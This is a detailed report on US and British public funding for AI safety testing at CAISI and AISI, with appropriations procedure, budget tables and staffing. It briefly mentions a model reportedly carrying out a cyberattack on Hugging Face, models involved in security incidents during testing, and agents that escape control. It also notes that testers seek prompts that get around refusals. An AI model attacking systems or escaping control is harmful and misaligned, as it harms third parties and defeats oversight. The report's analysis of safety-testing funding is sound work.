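# Public money for AI safety testing compared with defense AI budgets in the United States and Britain

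## The bodies compared and how they get their money

Public money for AI safety testing pays government staff to find out what advanced AI models can do, how people could misuse them and how well their safeguards hold. In the United States, the main civilian body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and is called CAISSI in reports from November 2026. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both bodies test models that private companies build, and neither began as a regulator.

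Defense and security agencies spend money on AI mostly to use it. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War) buys and develops AI for weapons, planning, logistics and office work. The intelligence agencies use it to sort through more images and intercepted messages than analysts could review, and they publish little about their budgets beyond yearly totals. The Department of Energy is a mixed case because it runs civilian science laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers but also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Some of this security money also pays for testing, so the two kinds of spending overlap.

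### What testing a frontier model involves

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, lists what CAISI is to examine: cybersecurity threats, chemical and biological threats, leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and the general state of AI progress.

An evaluation usually begins with a particular harm, such as an untrained person making a pathogen or a criminal breaking into a company's network. Specialists then write tasks that represent parts of the work needed to cause that harm. Some tasks are questions with known answers. Others give the model software tools and let it run for hours in a simulated computer network as an agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions without a person directing each one). The testers repeat each task many times and try hard to get the model's best result, since a low score may only mean that they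 gave it poor tools or instructions. Separately, experts test the safeguards by looking for prompts that get around the model's refusals and recording how much effort that takes.

Most of these costs recur every year, so a single large grant suits an evaluator badly. AI companies also want to hire the people who can write a realistic hacking task or judge a laboratory protocol. Long agent runs use a lot of computing power, and if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are free to download, the evaluator has to run the model on hardware that it owns or rents. For closed models, the evaluator depends on the developer, because only the developer can provide a model before its release or supply a version without safeguards. Once the best models pass nearly every task in a test set, the set no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one, and someone has to write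 a harder set.

### From a request to money in hand

CAISI's funding for fiscal year (FY) 2027, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, starts as a request from NIST to the Department of Commerce. The department fits the request to its own priorities and the administration's, then passes it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which reviews it again. The president then sends Congress a budget for the whole government, as he did for FY2027 in April 2026. This process starts long before the fiscal year begins. The calendar that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026 already includes the first work on the budget for FY2028, which begins in October 2027.

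A budget request doesn't give an agency any money to spend, and Congress is free to ignore it. For example, the president requested about $3.96 billion for FY2027 for the National Science Foundation, which shares a spending bill with NIST, after Congress had enacted $8.75 billion for FY2026. The House committee's bill has $7 billion and the Senate committee's draft about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. Of these four amounts, Congress has provided only the $8.75 billion.

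In Congress, an authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and may cap its funding, while an appropriation is a law that lets the agency spend a stated sum. *Appropriations Report Language* (Aherne, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, describes this as a separation of policy decisions from funding decisions. A program can have either without the other, and the rules of both chambers require the appropriations committees to list any money in their bills that lacks an authorization. The Pentagon gets a new authorization act almost every year, while civilian science agencies often go years without one.

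Twelve regular appropriations bills fund most federal agencies. NIST's money is in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which also funds the FBI, federal prisons, weather forecasting and NASA. The Pentagon has a separate bill, which also includes most intelligence funding, and the Department of Energy is in a third. CAISI therefore competes for money directly with programs such as prisons and NASA, and only indirectly with defense programs. The administration requested $75.159 billion for the whole Commerce, Justice and Science bill for FY2027, 9 percent less than the FY2026 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The version in the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) totals $77.341 billion.

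Each chamber's committee explains its bill in a report, which also contains instructions to agencies. After the House and Senate settle their differences, the negotiators issue a final text and a joint explanatory statement, which Aherne ranks as the most authoritative guide to what Congress intended. Then both chambers vote and the president signs. He signed the FY2026 act that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year.

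Money that Congress appropriates goes through more steps before it reaches CAISI. OMB releases appropriations in portions, and NIST draws up a spending plan that divides its money among laboratories and units. Gates and Szakal list the executive branch's review of the FY2026 plan as a separate stage. Delay in these steps can undo what Congress has enacted, because much federal money expires if an agency does not commit it in time. The law sets some limits on delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, states in its standard manual, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), that an agency holding back one-year money must release it early enough to commit it before the year ends.

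There is disagreement about how well those limits work. The two Democrats in line to lead the appropriations committees consider "pocket rescissions" illegal, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). In a pocket rescission, a president asks to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress has answered. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their funds. Part of the Senate's response, in its FY2027 drafts, is stricter reporting on spending plans.

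### Floors, ceilings and the weight of a report

CAISI has no account of its own. Its money is part of a lump sum for NIST's research, and Congress uses a few stock phrases to control how money within a lump sum is spent. "Not less than" (or "no less than") means the agency must keep at least the stated amount for the stated purpose and may not move any unspent part of it to something else. "Not more than", "not to exceed" and, in its ordinary sense, "up to" set a maximum.

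A spending ceiling does not require an agency to spend any money. The GAO manual gives an example from 2002, when Congress had allowed the State Department to give "not more than" $34 million to the United Nations Population Fund. The head of GAO concluded that the law did not require the department to give the fund anything. Likewise, if a unit's funding is set at "up to" a certain amount, its parent agency can lawfully spend much less than that maximum on it.

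According to GAO, instructions in a committee report or a budget request do not legally bind an agency unless Congress writes them into the appropriations act or another statute makes them binding. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture wanted to spend a lump sum on existing projects, although the congressional committees had written in their reports that the money was for new ones. GAO found this permissible because the act itself did not mention new projects. In most cases an agency may even spend nothing on a program funded from a lump sum, provided that no law makes the program mandatory and the money goes to other purposes that Congress has authorized.

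The FY2026 "no less than" wording for NIST's AI work appears in the explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) has a short section on that statement. Such sections usually direct agencies to treat the statement like one from a formal conference between the two chambers, as Aherne explains. This gives the statement authority, but less than a law has.

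Agencies mostly follow such instructions anyway, because they have to ask the same committees for money the next year. The budget scholar Allen Schick, quoted by GAO, warns that if an agency defies a report, Congress may write the instruction into the next act or give the agency a smaller appropriation. This threat presumably works best on agencies whose leaders want more money, and less well on an administration that is asking for cuts.

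### One-time money and frozen budgets

The money described so far is discretionary, meaning that Congress decides on it through appropriations acts. Mandatory money comes from other laws. Reconciliation is a special procedure for passing some of those laws with a simple majority in the Senate, where an ordinary appropriations bill in practice needs 60 votes out of 100. (NIST's budget office also uses "reconciliation" to mean settling differences between House and Senate bills.) A party with a narrow majority can use the procedure to give an agency a very large sum, often to spend over several years. The sum does not normally recur, and it does not raise the agency's regular budget. The Senate committee's FY2027 defense draft moves $69 billion from reconciliation into the regular budget, which Akin attributes to appropriators' concern about funding more of defense through reconciliation.

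When regular bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at about the previous year's rate. Bloomberg Government's *What a Continuing Resolution Means for Federal Contractors, Agencies, and Appropriations Strategy* notes that it generally also bars new activities. A unit of steady size can operate this way for a few months, but one that was due to grow cannot count on the money for the staff and computing power it had planned. If the increase arrives in spring, the unit has half a year left to spend it. CAISI is in this position, since the FY2027 request would more than double its funding. NIST might be able to shift some money to CAISI from other laboratories, but their funding is frozen too.

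The bar on new starts affects military programs too. Before FY2018, the Pentagon identified about 75 weapons programs that the bar would delay, according to the Congressional Research Service. An exception called an "anomaly" lets a named program exceed last year's level or start something new. OMB has sent Congress a list of anomalies for the next stopgap, and the largest sums on it are military. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the list includes more than $20 billion for submarines and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense project, compared with $2 billion for NASA's moon program.

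A stopgap can also become the budget for the whole year, as it did in FY2025, when a single continuing resolution replaced all twelve bills. None of the three earlier full-year resolutions since 2000 had covered every bill, as the table in the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* shows.

### The British route

Britain sets budgets for several years at once. In a spending review, the Treasury gives each department one limit for day-to-day spending and another for capital, which in British accounts includes most research and development as well as buildings and computers. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets up to 2029–30, with each financial year starting on 1 April. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then divides its total among research funding bodies, its own programs and units such as AISI.

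Parliament votes every year on spending totals for each department, and a government with a majority in the House of Commons can expect to get the amounts it requests. Members also approve an advance before each financial year begins, so British departments do not face American-style shutdowns.

AISI's budget therefore depends on what its own department decides. A multi-year allocation lets a unit hire people and sign computing contracts with some idea of what it will have in two years' time, which no American agency on annual appropriations can do. But AISI's share has no protection comparable to a "not less than" clause in an American act. Ministers can move money between programs, and a new government can hold a new review. The limits are also set in cash, so unexpected inflation reduces what they buy. A British allocation is much firmer than a president's request, but its figures for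 later years are still plans.

### Where fiscal year 2027 stands

Congress had completed none of the twelve regular appropriations bills for FY2027 by early December 2026. The House had passed three and the Senate none. A continuing resolution that the president signed on 2 September funds the government through 11 December, as International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports.

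Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, released drafts of all twelve bills between 10 and 16 November. The drafts covering NIST and the Department of Energy came out with explanatory statements on 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and the defense draft came out on 16 November. Akin thinks the committee will almost certainly not mark up the drafts and that they will not reach the Senate floor, so they serve as opening positions for a negotiation.

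No further funding law had passed by 4 December. The day before, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had said that negotiators needed to release the text of a stopgap over the weekend (Henderson, 2026, *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*). *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*, in The Business Times, reports that lawmakers were working toward an extension into late March and that the main obstacle was a Democratic demand to restrict money for the war with Iran. The chairman of the House committee, Tom Cole, still wanted a package running to the end of the fiscal year.

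OMB's list is based on a stopgap funding bill lasting until 31 March. That would keep most agencies at roughly FY2026 rates for the first half of FY2027. It would also leave the final bills to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the amounts in the November drafts may well change again.

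## American civilian funding: NIST and its AI testing center

Congress has provided about $10 million a year for CAISI since the center's first budget. The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023, a month into FY2024. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it received $10 million in each year from FY2024 through FY2026. The FY2025 figure reflects that year's full-year continuing resolution. Funding has stayed flat through a change of government and a change of the center's name, and inflation has reduced what it buys.

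No law establishes the center, so Congress has never authorized a sum for it. The table separates what Congress has enacted from requests and proposals.

| Category | Fiscal year | Sum for the center | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2024 | $10 million | First budget, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| Enacted | 2025 | $10 million | Full-year continuing resolution |
| Enacted | 2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement to the FY2026 act |
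| Requested | 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | President's budget of April 2026 |
| Proposed appropriation | 2027 | Up to $15 million | House committee report |
| Authorized | All years | None | No law establishes the center |
| Proposed authorization | 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | H.R. 9363, approved in committee |
| Proposed authorization | 2027–2032 | $100 million a year | Amendment to H.R. 9363, withdrawn |

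### A floor for NIST and a ceiling for CAISI

The FY2026 explanatory statement gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, of which "up to" $10 million is to expand the work through CAISI. The minimum covers NIST's AI program as a whole, which also produces guidelines, benchmarks and technical standards, while CAISI has only a maximum. NIST could therefore comply by spending $55 million on its other AI work and nothing on the center.

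Other parts of the FY2026 deal make that unlikely. Congress directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports, and CAISI is the unit that does this. The deal also bars agencies from moving money in ways that cut a program's staff or funding by more than 5 percent, unless Congress agrees. Federal Budget IQ lists further conditions, including 45 days' notice of layoffs and a spending plan within 45 days of enactment, which for NIST meant early March 2026.

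For a program with $10 million, a 5 percent cut is $500,000, so NIST could not quietly halve CAISI in the middle of the year. However, the cut is measured from a starting figure, which, where Congress has set no minimum, is presumably the amount in NIST's own spending plan. The restrictions make it harder to cut CAISI after the plan is in place, but they don't oblige NIST to plan for the full $10 million.

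NIST has considerable discretion over which AI projects to fund. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two AI centers that MITRE, a nonprofit research company, will operate. One is for manufacturing and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. The investment is twice CAISI's annual appropriation, though it may cover several years.

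An agency's appropriation also differs from the money it commits. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which justifies the president's request, gives both figures for the AI program as a whole. In FY2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI and committed $38.2 million, about a quarter less. A federal hiring freeze that year probably explains some of the difference, since NIST had 81 AI positions but only 67 full-time equivalents (one equivalent is one person working full time for a year). NIST's research account can carry unspent money forward, and for FY2026 the agency expected to commit $70.0 million to AI against an appropriation of $56.0 million, but that was too late for testing that needed staff in 2025.

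### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

Sources give three different totals for CAISI's current budget. One of them, $10 million, is the appropriation or, more precisely, the maximum that Congress told NIST to use for the center.

The second total is $11.0 million, which Gates and Szakal use as the starting point for the FY2027 increase. NIST's submission also lists an existing base of $11 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling. NIST's whole AI program, at $56.0 million, is also $1 million above its $55 million floor, so the simplest explanation is that NIST added $1 million from the rest of its research money. Because the ceiling is only in the explanatory statement, a small excess is mostly for NIST and the committees to resolve.

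The third total, about $15 million, comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It adds the $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan that is spread over two years.

Congress created that fund in 2017 to help agencies replace outdated computer systems without waiting for a regular appropriation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, runs it. An agency proposes a project to a board led by the federal chief information officer. If the board approves, the agency signs an agreement, and GSA transfers the money in installments as the project reaches agreed milestones. Agencies were originally supposed to repay everything, normally within five years, so that the fund could lend the money again. After Congress added $1 billion in 2021, the fund began to accept partial or minimal repayment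 for some projects.

How much NIST must repay therefore depends on the written agreement, and Transformer does not report its terms. Full repayment over five years would cost $2 million a year, a fifth of CAISI's appropriation. If the agreement requires only a token repayment, the loan is close to a grant. Either way, it is one-time money for technology, so CAISI can't rely on it for permanent salaries.

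NIST's budget tables give another reason to doubt the $15 million. They show a transfer of $4.3 million from GSA "for IT modernization" in FY2025 and none in FY2026. NIST doesn't name the fund, but the source, purpose and size fit a first installment of the loan. If so, a total of $15 million for FY2026 requires a second installment that NIST had not entered in its tables when it sent them to Congress in April 2026. The $10 million figure is better for comparing years because it excludes both the loan and whatever NIST chose to add.

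### A larger center in a smaller agency

The administration wants to increase CAISI's budget. Gates and Szakal's slides show it rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, or 155 percent, while the written submission gives a total of $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, contains the numbers that explain the difference. Funding for NIST's whole AI program would rise by $17.0 million, of which $16.053 million is to expand CAISI. The other $0.947 million is a routine adjustment to the existing AI budget, mostly for pay and prices. The slides count all $17.0 million as CAISI's. The $27 million total is more accurate because the adjustment covers the whole $56 million program, and CAISI's proportional share of it would be only about $0.2 million.

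NIST would use $11 million of the increase for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, looking at their performance, weaknesses and national security threats. The other $5 million is for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values." NIST has also set a target for results. With the increase, it plans to publish 8 reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the plan is 4 reports in 2027 and 5 a year from 2029. (Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, two months after NIST submitted these targets.)

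The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54 percent, from $1,847.1 million to $854.0 million. Most of that cut comes from omitting earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, here mainly at outside institutions. Earmarks make up $663.2 million of the FY2026 total. NIST passes this money on and can't use it to run its laboratories, and a president's request normally leaves it out. *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker from the American Institute of Physics, excludes earmarks from its charts unless otherwise noted.

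| Millions of dollars | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2027 House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| NIST laboratory programs | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |

Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget would fall from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, or 28 percent. More than half of the cut would come from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a $175 million network of centers that advise small manufacturers. Another $40.2 million would come from building work. The laboratory budget, which includes CAISI's money, would fall by $114.7 million, or 14 percent.

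That is still a large cut, and AI is the only program in NIST's entire request with an increase beyond routine adjustments. Quantum research would go from $90.0 million to $62.0 million and biotechnology from $57.4 million to $38.0 million. Fundamental and applied metrology, NIST's core measurement science, would lose $52.9 million against its adjusted base. The cybersecurity program would shrink slightly. An AI evaluator in a measurement agency benefits because it can draw on colleagues who know biology or computer security, but the request would cut the budgets for that expertise while expanding the team that might use it.

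The administration has proposed a similar pattern across the whole spending bill, raising the Department of Justice's budget by 13.0 percent while cutting the Department of Commerce's by 12.4 percent and the science agencies' by 31.3 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI's increase is an exception to the overall cut at Commerce, its parent department. NIST justifies the increase by citing the security threats that CAISI examines and American dominance in the AI market.

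Congress may not accept the proposed cuts. For FY2026, MeriTalk reported, the administration asked for $325 million less for NIST than the year before, but Congress slightly increased the agency's funding, even excluding earmarks. The appropriations committees could also reject the extra $16 million for CAISI, even if they protect the laboratories.

### What the committees have offered

The House Appropriations Committee would provide "up to" $15 million for CAISI in FY2027, 50% more than the FY2026 ceiling. NIST would have to use part of this money for a new grant program on hardware security for AI chips and on ways to verify the chips' location, which matters for enforcing export controls. It would then have to publish voluntary standards based on the results. The committee's report doesn't set a size for the grant program, and any grants would reduce the amount left for testing models.

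If CAISI had $15 million to spend in FY2026, including the loan, the House amount would not raise its spending once the loan money ran out. After the chip grants, the center might have less for evaluations than before.

The committee's wording for CAISI is also weak, because it again sets a maximum rather than a minimum. On the same page of its report, the committee sets aside "not less than" the FY2026 level for quantum research, even though the administration wanted to cut that research by almost a third and chose AI as the field to expand. The report also calls for several pieces of AI guidance from NIST, including a security framework for AI systems and recommendations on open-source models. Both are due within 180 days of enactment, and the report provides no separate money for either.

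The House Appropriations Committee's bill would keep the manufacturing centers that the administration wants to close, but it would give the laboratories no more than the president requested. Committee Democrats put the laboratory amount at $725 million without community projects, $119 million below FY2026. The committee reported the bill, H.R. 8845, to the full House on 15 May 2026 (House Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027*, 2026).

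The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of $81.06 billion for the Senate draft of November 2026, about $3.7 billion more than the House committee recommends. It lists AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies. The larger total makes it easier for negotiators to raise CAISI's funding without taking money from NIST's laboratories, but CAISI would still have to compete for the extra money with the 2030 census, NASA and law enforcement.

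In an April 2026 letter, before the House committee wrote its bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations urged House appropriators to raise both the $55 million and the $10 million, but did not propose a figure. The signatories included universities, AI safety groups, the software company Workday and a software industry association.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

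H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law for the first time. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with support from both parties. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032 and rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

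The $20 million would still depend on yearly appropriations, so the bill's main value would be legal. Apart from conditions in the yearly spending act, few laws now prevent the administration from renaming CAISI, changing its duties or closing it. A law that established the center and listed its duties would be harder to undo. It might also help the center recruit, because candidates could be more confident that their jobs would last.

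Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, considers $20 million too little for the responsibilities the center would have. He offered an amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed and that the answer should be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, also favored a higher figure but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

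Transformer gives a more procedural explanation. House practice prevents a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and this bill already authorized the full $20 million allowed. Transformer's two sources say this rule stopped amendments for more money before members formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call reports that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it. In both accounts, the bill stayed at $20 million.

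The $100 million and $20 million figures are hard to compare because they assume different roles for CAISI. The $100 million comes from the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) released in June. According to Transformer, that draft would have given CAISI a much larger job, including licensing and overseeing the private organizations that would audit AI developers. H.R. 9363 mostly covers what the center already does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that he expects $20 million would let CAISI continue its present work with modest improvements.

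Obernolte still defends the higher number for the center's existing mission. At a hearing on 22 July 2026, he told Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year." He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The incident is a good argument for more thorough testing, but it doesn't show how much that testing would cost. Obernolte gave no breakdown of staff, computing power and contracts in his June explanation or his July remarks, so the $100 million is better understood as a rough judgment of scale than as an itemized estimate.

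The authorization proposed in H.R. 9363 for FY2027 is also $7 million lower than the president's request. House appropriators have offered less than either amount.

By the July hearing the bill had cleared the Science Committee but had not passed the House. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

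### Staff, pay and buildings

NIST lists 93 positions for its AI program in FY2026, only some of which are at CAISI. Britain's AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer. CAISI has still attracted some well-known specialists, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that NIST's director took over as acting head.

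According to the FY2027 request, $16 million would pay for 34 new permanent positions, including five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. NIST budgets $143,913 a year per position for most of the technical posts and $169,279 for the more senior ones. It expects to fill the positions gradually, so it counts them as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year.

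Kratsios told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty," meaning a few years in government before they move on. That could work for researchers who want public service on their record or who care about the subject. But CAISI would keep losing people who know how its tests work, and a center with few staff is less able to train replacements.

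Adding posts to a small base is straightforward once Congress provides the funds, but NIST's pay scales still limit what it can offer each person. H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well, because he did not yet know the right number.

Pay and benefits for the new employees would take about $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase in the first year. NIST plans to spend another $3.0 million on research and development contracts, $2.1 million on other services from outside the government and $1.8 million on equipment. The equipment budget is small for an organization that has to run large open-weight models itself, though some of the contracts may pay for computing.

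NIST also needs money for its buildings. The FY2027 construction request is $87.8 million, down from $128.0 million without earmarks in FY2026. Annual operating costs would take $53.8 million of the request. According to Gates and Szakal, the remaining $34 million or so would go to ventilation, roofs, elevators, emergency repairs, fire and life safety, and automated controls for a measurement laboratory that needs very stable conditions. None of the listed projects is a computing facility for AI testing.

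## British funding: the AI Security Institute and defense AI

Britain gave its testing body far more money at the start than the United States gave its own. In 2023 the government put £100 million into a new team, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, to study the risks of the most capable AI models. This was start-up money rather than an annual budget. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That month, in *AI Security Institute*, the science secretary, Kyle (2025), called national security a key pillar of the government's program.

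Official accounts give a consistent series of annual figures for AISI only from April 2025, so its earlier spending is unclear. *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) explains its revised budget to Parliament, lists no research and development (R&D) spending on AISI for 2024/25. It explains that AISI dates from the start of 2025/26. But AISI had been working under its earlier name for more than a year by then, so DSIT presumably charged those costs to another heading.

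### A cut followed by a freeze

In the June 2025 spending review, the government announced £240 million for AISI. The money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a program to expand the country's AI industry and use of AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025). In October, DSIT (2025) published R&D plans that spread the £240 million evenly over the four years from 2026/27, giving AISI £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025/26. This was a cash cut of 9 percent, followed by a freeze until March 2030.

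Inflation makes the cut deeper. The government usually compares budgets across years using the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the economy produces. In *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), the Campaign for Science and Engineering judged that the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, would be roughly flat in real terms in the later years of the plan. UKRI's cash budget rises by 2.1 percent in 2028/29 and 2.0 percent in 2029/30, so forecasters at the time must have expected inflation of about 2 percent a year.

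At that rate, £60 million in 2029/30 is worth £60 million divided by 1.02 four times over, or £55.4 million in 2025/26 prices.

| Financial year | AISI budget in the October 2025 plan | Value in 2025/26 prices, at 2 percent inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million |
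| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million |

The real cut over the whole period is 16 percent. With inflation at 3 percent, the final year's budget would be worth £53.3 million, a cut of 19 percent.

DSIT raised AISI's R&D budget for 2025/26 to £69.0 million later in the year. From that higher figure, the planned drop to £60 million is 13 percent in cash terms, and the cut by 2029/30 is 20 percent in real terms.

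A footnote to AISI's line in DSIT's table describes the £60 million as reflecting "planned activity to maintain current operations," which is hard to reconcile with a lower budget. Some of the 2025/26 money may have paid for one-time items such as equipment, in which case £60 million could support the same staff for a while. But the plan included no increase to cover the harder tests and longer runs that better models require.

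Of the nine organizations and programs that DSIT lists, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programs get less cash at the end of the period than in 2025/26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative projects, more than doubles to £400 million. The National Measurement System, which funds the kind of measurement science NIST does in the United States, goes from £130 million to £145 million, growing slightly faster than 2 percent inflation. AISI's £240 million is about 0.4 percent of the department's four-year R&D budget of £58.5 billion, so a small increase for AISI would have had little effect on the rest of the budget.

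### The extra £120 million

The freeze lasted about half a year in practice. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI on 24 October 2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the budget confirmed the investment four days later. If all the money arrives by March 2030, AISI's four-year total rises from £240 million to £360 million.

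HM Treasury does not give a period for the new £120 million, although the same announcement spreads £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, a separate research body, over three years. An even split over the three financial years from April 2027 would add £40 million a year and bring AISI's annual budget to £100 million. In 2029/30 that budget would be worth about £92 million in 2025/26 prices, a third more than the £69 million AISI had in 2025/26. If the government instead spends the new money over two years, AISI would have £120 million a year in 2027/28 and 2028/29, but it would have to hire and sign contracts knowing that its budget would then return to £60 million.

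Part of the addition only makes up for the earlier cut. At 2 percent inflation, AISI would have needed about £290 million over the four years to keep its 2025/26 spending power, £50 million more than the original plan. That leaves around £70 million of the addition for growth.

The increase followed several security failures. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also been involved in security incidents during testing. The technology trade association techUK had also asked the Treasury to increase AISI's funding, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

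AISI receives £120 million, or 29 percent, of the £415 million that techUK counts for AI security in the autumn package. The largest item is £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Another £40 million goes to a National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security reports will investigate and respond to incidents involving AI agents that escape control. That work is close to AISI's subject, so some of the new money for AI risk is going to new bodies rather than to AISI.

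### What a civilian research budget protects

AISI's money comes from the R&D budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is part of the department's capital spending, and not from a defense or intelligence account. DSIT includes the AISI figure in its memorandum because a parliamentary committee asked for it, and says that the R&D table is not a firm spending commitment. The figure covers only R&D, so it would leave out any administrative costs that DSIT pays from its day-to-day budget.

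Under the settlement, AISI does not have to justify its existence every year. CaSE welcomed the October plan as the first multi-year R&D budget since 2022 and said it gave research bodies more security and a better chance to plan.

The department can still move AISI's money. The Treasury ring-fences some budgets, and a department needs its permission to use savings from them elsewhere. DSIT's memorandum lists loans and investments, and depreciation, as ring-fenced, but not AISI. The department was discussing a revised list with the Treasury at the time.

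Program budgets can change substantially within a year. In 2025/26 the R&D budget of the Office for Life Sciences, another program in the same table, fell from £129 million to £22.3 million. DSIT transferred £43.1 million of the difference to the health department and the governments of Scotland and Wales, and moved the rest to UKRI to run programs on its behalf. The work may have continued, but the budget line was a poor guide to what the office would spend. AISI gained £3 million in the same revision. The memorandum explains only changes of more than 10 percent, so the reason for that increase is unclear.

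In October 2025, DSIT described its approach as "more agile" and told readers to treat its figures as a guide. It planned to carry some money over between years, redirect unspent program money, and put less into work that was not delivering results. If AISI hires more slowly than planned, DSIT could let it keep the unspent money for the following year, which would suit a body that competes for scarce specialists, or give the money to another program. DSIT had also left £3.1 billion of its four-year R&D budget unallocated, so it could raise AISI's budget without cutting anything else.

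The settlement's final year, 2029/30, is also less certain. The day-to-day budgets end a year before the capital budgets, so ministers will have to hold another review before that year begins, and they could reopen the capital plans at the same time.

A bigger disruption came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT. Members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science funding while DSIT's successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, was being set up. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said such a reorganization takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models." He wanted reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum.

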